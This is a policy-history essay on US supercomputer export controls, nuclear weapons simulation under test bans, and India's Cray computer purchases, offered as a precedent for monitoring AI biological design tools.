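# Supercomputer export controls and nuclear simulation as a precedent for monitoring AI biological design

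## Why governments tried to control computers used for weapons design

Supercomputer export controls require manufacturers to get their government's permission before shipping powerful computers to certain foreign buyers. Officials call a computer fast enough to need permission for some destinations a high-performance computer (HPC); "supercomputer" is the older word for the most powerful of these. The United States has had such controls since the 1980s. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists code-breaking, conventional weapons and military operations among the reasons. Another reason, and the focus here, was nuclear weapons design. A state that can calculate how a warhead will behave may need fewer test explosions, which other states can detect.

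Biology now raises a similar worry. Researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) to design proteins and other biological molecules, and they do some work on computers that might once have needed a laboratory.

### Licences, end users and foreign availability

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Three US departments handle export licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. The Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, the State Department licenses munitions, and the Treasury administers restrictions that follow from economic sanctions. Most computers are dual-use goods, so Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses their export. In the 1990s, the Departments of State, Defense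 and Energy helped Commerce with computer exports. Energy also ran the American nuclear weapons laboratories.

Most dual-use exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item's technical characteristics, destination country, end use and end user. In November 1999 GAO reported that 141 of the computers bound for certain sensitive countries, 3.4 per cent of the total, had required a licence.

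End use is what the buyer does with the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations define the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. They separately define the purchaser, the intermediate consignee (an agent who takes possession along the way) and the ultimate consignee, any of whom may be someone other than the end user. The distinction matters because a trading company can sign for a computer that ends up in a weapons laboratory.

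Some licence requirements depend only on the end use or end user. *EAR Part 744*, a Commerce Department slide deck on the Export Administration Regulations by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, calls these "catch-all" controls. An item that normally needs no licence requires one if the exporter knows that it is meant for nuclear explosive work, or if the Bureau of Industry and Security has told the exporter so. The restricted end uses also include the design of biological weapons. American law therefore already covers an ordinary office computer sold to someone who plans to design a pathogen with it, though the main difficulty is that somebody has to know about the plan for the control to apply.

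Foreign availability is the extent to which a controlled country can buy or build a comparable item without the controlling state. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 768*, the Secretary of Commerce assesses whether the item is available in fact, comes from a non-US source, exists in sufficient quantity and is of comparable quality. For a controlled country, "sufficient" means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would add little to its military potential. If all four conditions are met, the Secretary lifts the national security control or approves the disputed licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse. The President can override the finding, but must then negotiate with the governments of the countries that supply the alternative.

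GAO and the regulation differ on whether a country's own production counts as foreign availability. GAO held that a domestic ability to build HPCs did not meet all the criteria in the statute, but under the regulation an item is available in fact if the country produces it. The wider sense is more useful in practice because a state that can assemble its own machine doesn't need a licence. The level of foreign availability for computers rises every year, and Commerce officials told GAO that the key to effective controls was to set them above that level.

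### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Refusing a licence achieves little if the buyer can go to another supplier. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which they set up in 1949. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of technology, including computers and software, that they would keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom never had treaty status. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes it as a gentlemen's agreement, kept informal because some governments wanted to play down their trade discrimination against the East. Members could still block one another's exports.

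CoCom's effectiveness is hard to establish. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But he was assessing his own department's work, and shortly afterwards the CIA disclosed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. The best-known breach emerged in 1987, when American analysts found unusually advanced propellers on Soviet submarines. A Japanese firm, Toshiba, and a Norwegian one, Kongsberg, had sold the Soviets the milling machinery. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the controls probably mattered, but that the gap was perhaps due more to the inefficient Soviet economy, which struggled to absorb the technology it did obtain. Controls would presumably delay a country with a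 more capable industry by less.

CoCom restricted sales only to Communist countries, so controlling supercomputer sales to other countries required a separate arrangement. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main manufacturers, agreed to coordinate those sales. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in a briefing for Congress titled *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, call this the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputer exports explicitly to stop more states from acquiring nuclear and similar weapons.

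Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that the early system was effective until the mid to late 1980s because supercomputers were difficult to acquire or run in secret. The machines were large, manufacturers built few of them, and buyers needed the vendor's help long after delivery. Even then, American firms complained that Japan enforced the guidelines more loosely and so won customers that the American firms had to turn away.

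CoCom disbanded in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict exports to. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed in 1996, is much looser. It has 42 participating states, including Russia and India but not China, and does not target particular countries. Members keep a common control list, report their transfers of listed goods twice a year, and report refusals to export the more sensitive ones within 60 days. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, so one member can sell what another has just refused to sell, a practice known as undercutting. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Russia has obstructed updates to the list and used the information sharing to gather intelligence.

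### From the Soviet military to new nuclear states

The purpose of the controls had shifted by the time CoCom ended. Its members had wanted to preserve a military lead over the Soviet Union, which had possessed nuclear weapons since 1949. As the Soviet bloc broke up, attention moved to states that did not have nuclear weapons or had only recently begun to acquire them. In 1989 Senator John Glenn, a leading advocate of tight computer controls, warned against taking comfort from the absence of observed nuclear tests. He argued that nations could acquire an arsenal "without having to take the step of actually exploding, or even assembling one". Johnston reads this as a reference to virtual testing by computer. The quoted words do not mention computers, but Glenn's wider position on high-performance computers makes the reading plausible.

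The 1991 Gulf War strengthened the case for controls because it led to the discovery of secret weapons programmes in Iraq. President George H. W. Bush's administration had already launched the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which required exporters to apply for a licence if the Commerce Department warned them that a sale might serve a weapons programme.

The Soviet collapse also created a new way technology might leak. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), a group of American and Russian specialists, wrote in *High-Performance Computing* that Western governments had once doubted Moscow's willingness to prevent diversion but never its ability. After 1991 Moscow was apparently more willing to prevent it but was less able to, which fed concern about sensitive technology reaching countries such as Iraq and Iran. The group, which included the head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16,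 a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted Russian institutions to help prevent diversion, though CoCom had hardly relied on them.

This new purpose was harder to achieve. A control can preserve a lead even if some computers get through, as long as the other side stays behind. Delaying a state that has no bomb by a few years is useful, but other governments also want to know if it has a weapons programme.

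### What a computer does in weapons design

When weapons designers cannot calculate how a device will behave, they have to build something and test it. The designers of the first nuclear weapons had very little computing power. One of their problems was implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a mass of fissile material until a chain reaction takes hold. The mathematician John von Neumann saw that the compression would make the weapon more efficient, but with only desk calculators he could not work out how the compressed mass would finally behave. He suggested scale experiments instead, as Seidel recounts in *Physics Today*.

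Computers let weapons designers test designs without building them. A weapons code is a program that models how a nuclear explosive behaves. It divides the device into small regions and time into short steps, then calculates how pressure, temperature and the nuclear reactions change from one step to the next. The designer changes a dimension or a material, runs the code again and discards the versions that fail. ENIAC, the American general-purpose electronic computer, ran a calculation of this kind as its first practical job in 1945, to assess whether a thermonuclear bomb was feasible. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the results as largely inconclusive.

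Weapons designers quickly used up whatever computing capacity they had. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *From Kilobytes to Petabytes in 50 Years* (2002) recounts that the lab's first computer, a Univac, did as much arithmetic in under four years as 440 people could have done in a century of 40-hour weeks. Its successor was twelve times faster, yet a typical run still took about 100 hours because the scientists used the extra speed to add finer detail and more physics. The designers' need for better computers became urgent when the nuclear powers suspended testing at the end of the 1950s, and again when American underground testing stopped in the 1990s. But calculation replaces only some of the trials, and its results depend heavily on test data, the measurements from real explosions or experiments that designers use to check a code.

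Weapons calculations are also far harder to detect than nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and seismometers in other countries record it. A computer running a weapons code looks from the outside much like one running a weather forecast. Goodman and colleagues list several uses for the same class of machine, including weapons design, car crash simulation, the search for oil and gas, and drug design. One computer can do several of these jobs in a day, and users can reach it over a network from another city or country. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that advanced computing can reduce or remove the need for further tests in a country that already has test data, and so help it conceal its progress. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, such as who bought the machine, where it is, who logs in and what the logs contain.

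### Biological weapons and the question

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, it has no verification system and no international inspectorate to check whether its members comply. States spent much of the 1990s discussing and negotiating an inspection protocol, but the effort collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

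A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts the properties of proteins, genomes or other biological molecules, or proposes new ones. One model might predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence, while another might propose new sequences likely to bind to a chosen target. Vaccine and drug developers want these abilities, but so could someone trying to make a toxin more potent. As with a weapons code, the user can discard unpromising designs before making anything. The tool produces only a design file, so someone still has to make the molecule and test whether it works.

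The old computer controls took little account of biological weapons. When GAO asked in 1998 how particular countries would use high-performance computers to develop them, officials at the Defense Department and other agencies had no information. The precedent therefore comes from nuclear weapons, and the question is whether it applies to biological ones. If weapons development moves into computation, controls on computers or inspections of how people use them might reveal that work or slow it, but doing one does not guarantee the other. Refusing an export licence may delay a programme by years without telling outsiders anything new, and an inspector may discover a programme but have no power to stop it.

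Governments have tried several instruments, each of which takes hold at a different point:

- In a monitored sale, the buyer gets the computer but first signs a security safeguard plan, an undertaking to restrict users, keep logs and admit inspectors. India's purchase of an American Cray supercomputer in the 1980s is the main case.
- A performance threshold sets the speed above which an export to a given group of countries needs a licence. From 1991 to 2006 the United States measured that speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.
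- A visit after delivery, officially post-shipment verification, lets officials check where a computer is and what its owner does with it.
- A treaty ban forbids the calculation itself, whatever machine performs it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained one.
- A list of named users, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, imposes a licence requirement on exports to particular foreign organisations.
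- A reporting threshold for AI models requires developers to notify the government when a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes a set figure.

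## What computer simulation can do without nuclear tests

Most of these instruments are based on the assumption that a faster computer brings a state closer to building a nuclear weapon. A 1998 Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, lists three premises that must hold for computer export controls to work. Some important security problems must require high-performance computing to solve properly. Countries of concern must have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems. And the computers must have features that allow governments to control them.

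The first two premises hold for only some weapons work. A state building its first simple bomb needs very little computing. A state that wants to change or maintain advanced warheads without nuclear tests can use far more computing, but it also needs measurements from earlier tests to check the results.

### What weapons codes calculate

In a nuclear explosion, several processes happen at once and affect one another. Conventional explosives send a shock wave through metal, the metal compresses and flows, neutrons multiply, and the energy released pushes the material apart. The equations are non-linear, so doubling an input doesn't double the result, and for sophisticated designs nobody can solve them exactly. Designers approximate the answer with a very large number of small arithmetic steps.

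*The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories* identifies mesh computation and Monte Carlo modelling as the two main kinds of calculation. Mesh computation works through the device cell by cell and step by step. A Monte Carlo calculation can follow individual neutrons. The program uses random numbers to decide whether each simulated neutron escapes, bounces off a nucleus or splits one, then adds up the results for many neutrons. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neutrons, so halving the error requires four times as many.

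The arithmetic a mesh calculation requires also grows quickly with added dimensions and finer cells. A mesh with 1,000 cells along each side has a million cells in two dimensions and a billion in three. Halving the width of every cell in the three-dimensional mesh requires eight times as many cells and usually twice as many time steps, or about sixteen times as much arithmetic.

Designers can avoid much of this computation by assuming that a device is symmetric around its axis, so that a two-dimensional slice describes all of it. The assumption fails if the device has a crack or another irregularity on one side.

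In 1999 a US House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox published an investigation into China's acquisition of American military technology. It estimated that complete three-dimensional models required a million MTOPS or more. The committee judged that computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS were useful for two-dimensional models, though it was unclear how useful.

Such figures are not hard limits. A calculation that takes an hour on one computer takes about six weeks on one a thousand times slower, provided it has enough memory. Laboratories buy the fastest machines partly to avoid keeping expensive staff waiting. A state that cannot buy them may be able to wait longer or run a coarser model.

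The wait is harder to accept when designers need many runs. They are often unsure of several quantities, such as how a material behaves under extreme pressure, and want to see how much each one affects the result. Ten uncertain quantities with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, which would take one computer almost seven years at an hour per run. In practice designers run only a sample of the combinations, but a faster computer lets them run more.

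### Why the codes need test data

A simulation code can give a detailed answer that is wrong. Livermore's magazine acknowledged in 1998 that numerical approximations and simplified physics limited the fidelity of the codes then in use. A faster computer reduces the error from numerical approximation because it can divide the simulation into smaller cells. It can also run a fuller description of the physics, but the designers have to know that physics. If they have misunderstood how a material behaves, a faster computer will give more detailed results without correcting the error.

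Designers therefore validate a code by simulating a past nuclear test and comparing the result with what the instruments recorded. If the two agree, designers have some reason to trust the code for similar devices, but less reason the further a new design departs from the tested one. Agreement on a single test can also mislead, because two errors may cancel each other out in that device but not in the next.

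Experiments without a nuclear explosion supply some of the missing measurements. Laboratories can set off conventional explosives and study the resulting implosion with powerful X-rays, or use lasers to study matter at very high energy densities. These experiments check parts of a calculation, but only a nuclear test checks all of it. *ASCI and National Security* (1998), an article in Livermore's magazine *Science & Technology Review*, lists both non-nuclear experiments and archived nuclear test data as necessary for validating the new codes.

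The Department of Energy reached a similar view in a study it completed in June 1998. According to GAO, the department found that the impact of a new computer depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the state had relevant, high-quality test data. India and Pakistan had both exploded nuclear devices the month before, and the department thought the data from those explosions might let them make better use of computers rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS in their weapons programmes.

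Test data can also reduce the computing a job needs. A designer who has the measured result for a very similar device can rely on it and calculate only the differences. The Cox committee judged that stolen American test data would greatly reduce the computer performance China needed. Limits on hardware would then be less effective, and test data is harder to control than a supercomputer because someone can carry it out of a laboratory on a disk.

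### A first weapon, a compact warhead and an ageing arsenal

The Energy Department expected that a state new to nuclear weapons could probably build only rudimentary ones, for which personal computers were adequate. The historical record supports this. In 1945, before it had a general-purpose electronic computer, the United States bombed Hiroshima with a weapon whose design it had never tested in a nuclear explosion. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by the end of the 1980s without any confirmed test.

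Iraq's weapon designers used an ordinary IBM PS/2 desktop computer, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Johnston mentions a separate American licence, approved in 1988, for computers that may later have been used in Iraqi weapons design. Iraq never completed a bomb, so the episode does not show that its design would have worked. But Iraq also had not produced enough fissile material for a weapon, and a supercomputer would not have solved that problem.

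A compact thermonuclear warhead is much harder. It uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, and it must be small and light enough for a missile. American scientists began exploring hydrogen weapons during the Second World War but did not successfully test one until 1952, partly because they lacked adequate computers.

Even so, the computers eventually used to design warheads were weak by later standards. In the early 1960s, Los Alamos used an IBM machine called Stretch to produce prototypes of the compact warheads for the Minuteman missile. The Los Angeles Times describes Stretch as less powerful than a 1987 PS/2 personal computer. By that comparison, any office could buy as much computing power by the end of the 1980s as the Minuteman designers had used.

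The office could not buy a test site. The United States carried out almost a hundred nuclear tests in 1962 alone, and 1,054 between 1945 and 1992, which let its designers find and correct errors in their calculations. China carried out 45 tests before it stopped in 1996. The United States developed the Minuteman warheads using both Stretch and nuclear tests, so the computer's modest speed does not show that another state could do the same with a desktop machine and no tests.

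The newest American warhead design, the W88 for submarine-launched missiles, went into production in 1988. The American arsenal of the mid-2020s still consists of designs from that period or earlier, with later modifications. Johnston records that American trade law also began in 1988 to define a supercomputer as a machine capable of 160 million floating-point operations (arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point) per second.

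Maintaining those weapons without tests requires much more computing than designing them did. As a warhead ages, its materials change unevenly. Los Alamos National Laboratory explained in 2002 that the resulting defects break the symmetries designers had relied on to model the weapons. Simulations of aged warheads therefore have to be three-dimensional, which takes more computing, and most of the old tests did not cover warheads in that condition.

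The value of simulation also depends on how much test data a state already has. The Energy Department judged that, under a test ban, China would need high-performance computers more than any other country would. It thought computers would add less to Russia's programme because Russia had so much testing experience, though they could still increase Russia's confidence in its stockpile.

The Cox committee thought that two-dimensional modelling might be enough for small changes to a warhead design that had already passed a test, but that a state would need three-dimensional modelling for major changes or for a new warhead that would never be tested. It added that two-dimensional models became less useful as designs became more sophisticated, and that some uncertainty would always remain.

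### The dispute over what supercomputers contribute

In 1989 Senator Glenn warned that states could build an arsenal without exploding anything. Johnston took this to refer to simulation, and the title of Glenn's statement, "Supercomputers and Superbombs", supports that reading. The Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigned for tighter export controls, made a more detailed case in *Designing the Third World Bomb*. It warned that supercomputers could hasten the day when Indian missiles threatened all of China with hydrogen bombs, and pointed out that American designers optimised every nuclear weapon by simulation before testing it physically.

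Laboratories with a free choice of method relied on supercomputers, which is good evidence that the machines are useful but weaker evidence that a state cannot make progress without one. American designers also used the fastest computer available in the early 1960s, when that was Stretch.

Jack Worlton, a computing specialist with a Los Alamos background, took the opposite side. His *A Philosophy of Supercomputing* (1981) had already questioned some common beliefs about the machines, and in June 1990 he issued a report, *Some Myths About High Performance Computers and Their Role in the Manufacture of Nuclear Weapons*. He also complained that people used the word "supercomputer" so loosely that it no longer meant anything. This was a problem for anyone writing a regulation, because a claim about the world's most powerful machines could easily lead to controls on much more ordinary ones.

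Physics Today (1989) reported that the Pentagon had once said an upgraded Tektronix 4125, with the right software, could be used to design nuclear weapons. The article covered Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher's decision to relax personal computer controls that many scientists and business people considered futile. If the Pentagon was right, there was reason both to worry about proliferation and to doubt that computer controls could prevent it.

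The government was still divided in 1998. The Commerce Department told GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production and that many security applications ran satisfactorily on machines whose export nobody could control. When GAO asked for the research behind this view, Commerce cited a single Stanford study from 1995. The Defense Department called high-performance computing an enabling technology for modern warfare and considered it important in developing weapons of mass destruction. The two positions are partly compatible, because a technology can help a programme a great deal without being the limiting factor.

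People on both sides of the debate tended to treat useful computers as if they were necessary. The Wisconsin Project's *Helping Others Build the Bomb* says the Energy Department's 1998 study found that China, India and Pakistan would "need" computers capable of about four billion operations per second (4,000 MTOPS) to improve their designs. GAO also gives that speed as the top of the study's range for India and Pakistan, but it says the department said only that the two countries might make better use of such computers because of their new test data.

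Arquilla (1996), in *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive*, made a more careful case for export controls. He thought looser rules would do little to create new nuclear states, but might help states that already had some weapons build more and refine the designs without detection. He quoted Gary Milhollin, the Wisconsin Project's director, who feared that Russia and China would develop their arsenals further without underground tests and that the United States would be unable to monitor the work.

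Arquilla's version fits the evidence best. Glenn was right that a state could acquire nuclear weapons without a visible test, as South Africa did, but simple designs made that possible without supercomputers. The word "myth" in Worlton's title fairly describes the idea that a first bomb depends on a supercomputer. It would be wrong if applied to a state trying to modify thermonuclear warheads under a test ban. The Energy Department and the experience of the American laboratories both suggest that such work needs a lot of computing.

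The Cox committee's technical judgement also stands up well. It found that high-performance computers were not necessary for designing warheads but could help, and that data from any new Chinese tests would permit more accurate two-dimensional modelling of later design changes. The committee had weaker support for its judgement that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, and it conceded that information about how China used them for any military purpose was limited.

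### Stockpile stewardship and ASCI

The United States has run the largest trial of what computers can do without nuclear tests. It conducted its last test in September 1992 and then set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which maintains the arsenal through inspections, laboratory experiments and simulation. Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* puts the program's funding at roughly $4 billion to $5 billion a year, about the same as during the testing era.

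Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, told Discover that many of the weapons designers were "extremely skeptical, even to the point of being very negative" about the idea. They were used to making a prediction and then testing it, and under the new programme they could no longer test complete weapons.

The computing part of the programme was the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI). Its managers wanted much faster machines and new codes with fewer of the old simplifications. They wanted them soon because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explained, the people who had designed and tested the weapons were ageing along with the stockpile. The laboratory wanted these people to check the new simulations and train their successors while they still could.

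In February 1998 President Clinton announced at Los Alamos $50 million of contracts with four computer companies. The Department of Energy's *President Clinton Announces DOE Partnership with Computer Companies* (1998) gave a target of 30 trillion operations per second by 2001. Route Fifty's *Energy shoots for 100 teraFLOPS by 2004* (1998) reported the longer-term goal of 100 trillion floating-point operations per second by 2004 and a budget request of $517 million for the following year. Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998) described the first deliveries.

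| Date | Machine or target | Operations per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Minimum speed of a "supercomputer" in US trade law | 160 million | Johnston |
| December 1996 | First ASCI computer, from Intel | 1.8 trillion | Route Fifty |
| December 1998 | Planned computers from IBM and Silicon Graphics | 3 trillion | Route Fifty |
| 2001 | ASCI target | 30 trillion | Department of Energy |
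| 2004 | ASCI target | 100 trillion | Route Fifty |

The 1996 machine was more than 11,000 times as fast as the legal minimum for a supercomputer in 1988. It was also roughly as fast as the Cox committee considered necessary for three-dimensional modelling, since a million MTOPS is a trillion theoretical operations per second.

Useful three-dimensional results took several more years. By 2000, according to a government statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Livermore had completed the first three-dimensional simulation of the explosion of a primary, the fission stage of a thermonuclear weapon. In 2002 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced the first three-dimensional simulation of a complete weapon, which took nearly 3,000 hours, or about four months. This kind of work evidently required at least a million MTOPS, and designers who wanted many runs needed far more.

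In 2009 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, credited the programme with resolving significant problems in the stockpile. It described computing as the principal tool for combining the record of past tests with laboratory data and the designers' expertise. The computers therefore depended on that data and expertise, and a state that bought the same hardware would not get the American codes, the people who understood them or the results of more than a thousand nuclear tests.

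It is also easier to maintain a warhead by simulation than to design one. In 1999 an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputers Central to Nuke Test Ban's Failure* said that the laboratories were already modifying and certifying warheads by simulation alone, but he thought it was still an open question whether they could design an entirely new weapon that way. The United States has since modified several of its warheads without nuclear tests, but those modifications stay fairly close to designs it had tested.

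El Capitan, which Livermore dedicated to stockpile work in January 2025, reached about 1.7 quintillion operations per second in the November 2024 TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. That is nearly a million times the speed of the first ASCI computer.

At his confirmation hearing in April 2025, Brandon Williams, the nominee to run the agency responsible for the nuclear arsenal, said he would not advise a return to nuclear testing. On 30 October, President Trump announced that he had ordered the country to resume testing its nuclear weapons. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Fox News a few days later that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. He said the laboratories could simulate an explosion very accurately because they had taken detailed measurements during the tests of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s.

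Wright was defending his own department's programme, and outsiders cannot check the accuracy of classified codes. But the Energy Department gave the same reason in 1998, when it was assessing other countries. A state without that record could not make the same claim, however fast its computers were.

### Why the test ban treaty leaves simulation alone

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, commits its parties not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It doesn't mention computer simulation or limit the calculations its parties may run.

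The nuclear powers had an interest in keeping simulation legal. They were prepared to stop testing but intended to keep their weapons, so they needed another way to know whether the weapons still worked. When Clinton announced in 1995 that the United States would support a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small, he made the stewardship programme one of his conditions. A treaty that also banned simulation would have removed the method the American government expected to use to maintain its weapons without testing.

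India wanted the test ban treaty to stop the nuclear powers from improving their arsenals by any means, including simulation and other laboratory techniques, and to commit them to disarmament within a fixed period. It argued that the draft let countries with large test archives and advanced computers keep developing weapons, while denying everyone else the tests they would need to catch up. India refused to sign and blocked agreement at the negotiating conference in Geneva. Other governments took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it without India's support. India carried out its own nuclear tests less than two years later.

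The Indian complaint had some technical merit. A ban on explosions puts the smallest burden on the states that have already carried out the most, because their test data continue to make their simulation codes more reliable. But supporters of the narrower treaty pointed out a serious weakness in India's alternative, which was that nobody knew how to verify it.

The treaty provides for more than 300 monitoring stations to record ground vibrations, sound waves in the oceans and atmosphere, and radioactive material in the air, but these stations could not detect a calculation. To verify a ban on simulation, inspectors would have needed access to the most secret computers in each nuclear state, and probably to the codes themselves. They would then have had to distinguish calculations used to check an old warhead from those used to improve it, when the same program could do both. The 2015 agreement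 with Iran did ban some weapons modelling, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to maintain.

The test ban may also have increased the value of the computers export officials were trying to control. The Energy Department expected high-performance computers to have their greatest potential impact on the Chinese programme, particularly if all testing stopped. So a state that obeyed the treaty would have more reason to seek powerful computers, and other governments would learn less about its work because they would have fewer explosions to study.

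The treaty has still not entered into force, and in October 1999 the US Senate voted against ratifying it. Opponents doubted that simulation could keep the American arsenal reliable, while critics of the laboratories worried that it might work well enough to allow new weapons. The Los Angeles Times reported that the laboratories were rewriting their weapons codes to run on large numbers of linked, commercially available computers, which made exports of high-performance business machines a more pressing concern.

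## Monitored sales and India's Cray computers

Monitored sales are the closest precedent for watching how people use biological design tools. They let a buyer use a powerful computer for legitimate work while outsiders check what else people run on it.

Buyers disliked the conditions and had little reason to accept them if they could get a similar computer elsewhere. The United States therefore needed an understanding with Japan, the other main manufacturer.

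### The arrangements with Japan

India soon strained the 1984 arrangement between the two governments. It wanted an American supercomputer, and when talks with Washington stalled, it showed interest in a Japanese one. In November 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing for the order. By the end of December Washington was complaining that Japan was not following them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

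A firmer agreement followed in June 1991. In *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, Fitzwater (1991) announced that the two governments would treat any computer above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. Before any sale to a country that posed a national security or proliferation concern, they would consult each other and require strict safeguards against misuse. They might also refuse some applications outright. Sales to many friendly countries would become simpler, which mattered commercially because most American supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan.

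Fitzwater's example of a country of concern was one that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. India had not signed the treaty, so after 1991 it could expect much the same conditions from either supplier, at least formally.

By 1995 the threshold for requiring both a licence and a security plan had risen to 1,500 MTOPS, and the Pentagon wanted to raise it to 7,000. Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), which argued for keeping the controls tight, cites a State Department memo from that July that proposed ending the accord unless Japan accepted a looser limit. Washington, which had complained in 1986 that the Japanese were not keeping to the agreed rules, was now pressing Japan to relax the controls.

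### India's first Cray

India wanted at least two supercomputers, mainly to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150. At that speed, most of the ten days would have passed before the forecast was ready, so India had a real civilian need for a faster machine.

American officials had two main worries. The Soviet Union was India's chief arms supplier and might get access to the technology. India had also exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and might use the computer to design weapons.

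Negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of deadlock, but kept the details secret. The newspaper reported that the United States was widely believed to have stopped insisting on American operators and surprise inspections, both of which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. Sources close to the talks expected opposition in Washington to that concession.

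President Reagan wrote to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the US government had reviewed the agreements and found them a satisfactory basis for the sale. The American ambassador delivered the letter on 25 March 1987 (National Security Archive, 1987). It also covered a satellite launch, help with an Indian combat aircraft, Pakistan's nuclear programme and Afghanistan. The computer sale was part of a wider attempt to improve relations, which probably made a refusal more damaging for Washington.

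India had asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors, but the United States would release only the single-processor X-MP/14. India accepted the X-MP/14 in October 1987, days before Gandhi was due in Washington. The Los Angeles Times article *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million and reported that the two governments had signed two agreements, one for this sale and one setting guidelines for later computer exports to India.

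Limiting India to the smaller model was a modest restriction. In Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), an exchange in the upper house of India's parliament, the minister K. Natwar Singh said that the two models contained the same technology and identical processors. He was defending the purchase, but if he was right, a calculation that could use both processors of the larger model would take roughly twice as long on India's. A weapons designer could tolerate that delay, so preventing weapons work depended mostly on the safeguards.

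The computer went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) in the Delhi area. The centre records a dedication ceremony on 25 March 1989, exactly two years after the ambassador delivered Reagan's letter.

*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) says that the Americans sold the machine grudgingly, under strict conditions, and kept it under direct US security until 1994. This seems to conflict with the earlier report that Washington had dropped its demand for American operators. The earlier report may have been wrong, or American staff may have guarded the computer without operating it.

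Weather centres are among the easiest supercomputer sites to monitor. Forecasters run a few large programs on a regular schedule, so an unfamiliar user or a long unscheduled job should stand out. The safeguards seem to have stopped some people. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that staff had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, repeated the story because Cray officials cited it as proof that safeguards worked.

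Cray was not a neutral source, because it had another computer to sell. The Indian newspaper, however, presented the story as a complaint about American high-handedness and had no reason to overstate how well the safeguards worked. If the account is accurate, the controls worked against people who openly asked to do something the agreement forbade. The account is not evidence that the controls would have caught an approved user who ran a missile calculation and labeled it as meteorology.

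### The second machine and PARAM

India also agreed to buy a Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray built the machine, No. 1205, in about 1990. Bush administration officials then spent two years arguing over how to ensure that nobody used it to design nuclear weapons or missiles. The 1987 guidelines evidently had not settled that question. India withdrew from the purchase in December 1992.

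When Auerbach described No. 1205 in March 1993, it was in Cray's Wisconsin factory with its casing removed, and the company was using its insides to test replacement parts for other machines. The $10 million computer used eleven-year-old technology, and Cray could not find another buyer.

India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer. Within three years it had built PARAM, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers to work together on one problem. Clusters of this kind later undermined computer export controls much more widely. A PARAM cost about $350,000, and its buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia.

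According to Auerbach, the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, but that comparison probably overstates PARAM's usefulness. A program written for a single fast processor has to be divided before 256 slower ones can share it, and some problems do not divide well. Martin and Raghuram describe an attempt to move the weather centre's forecasting programs from the Cray to three Indian machines, including PARAM. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the PARAM version but by then worked for the American company selling Crays, said that the results were not exact and the performance was unstable. Vijay Bhatkar, who ran the centre that developed PARAM, answered that the program had been meant for a Cray and that his machine had still met the benchmarks.

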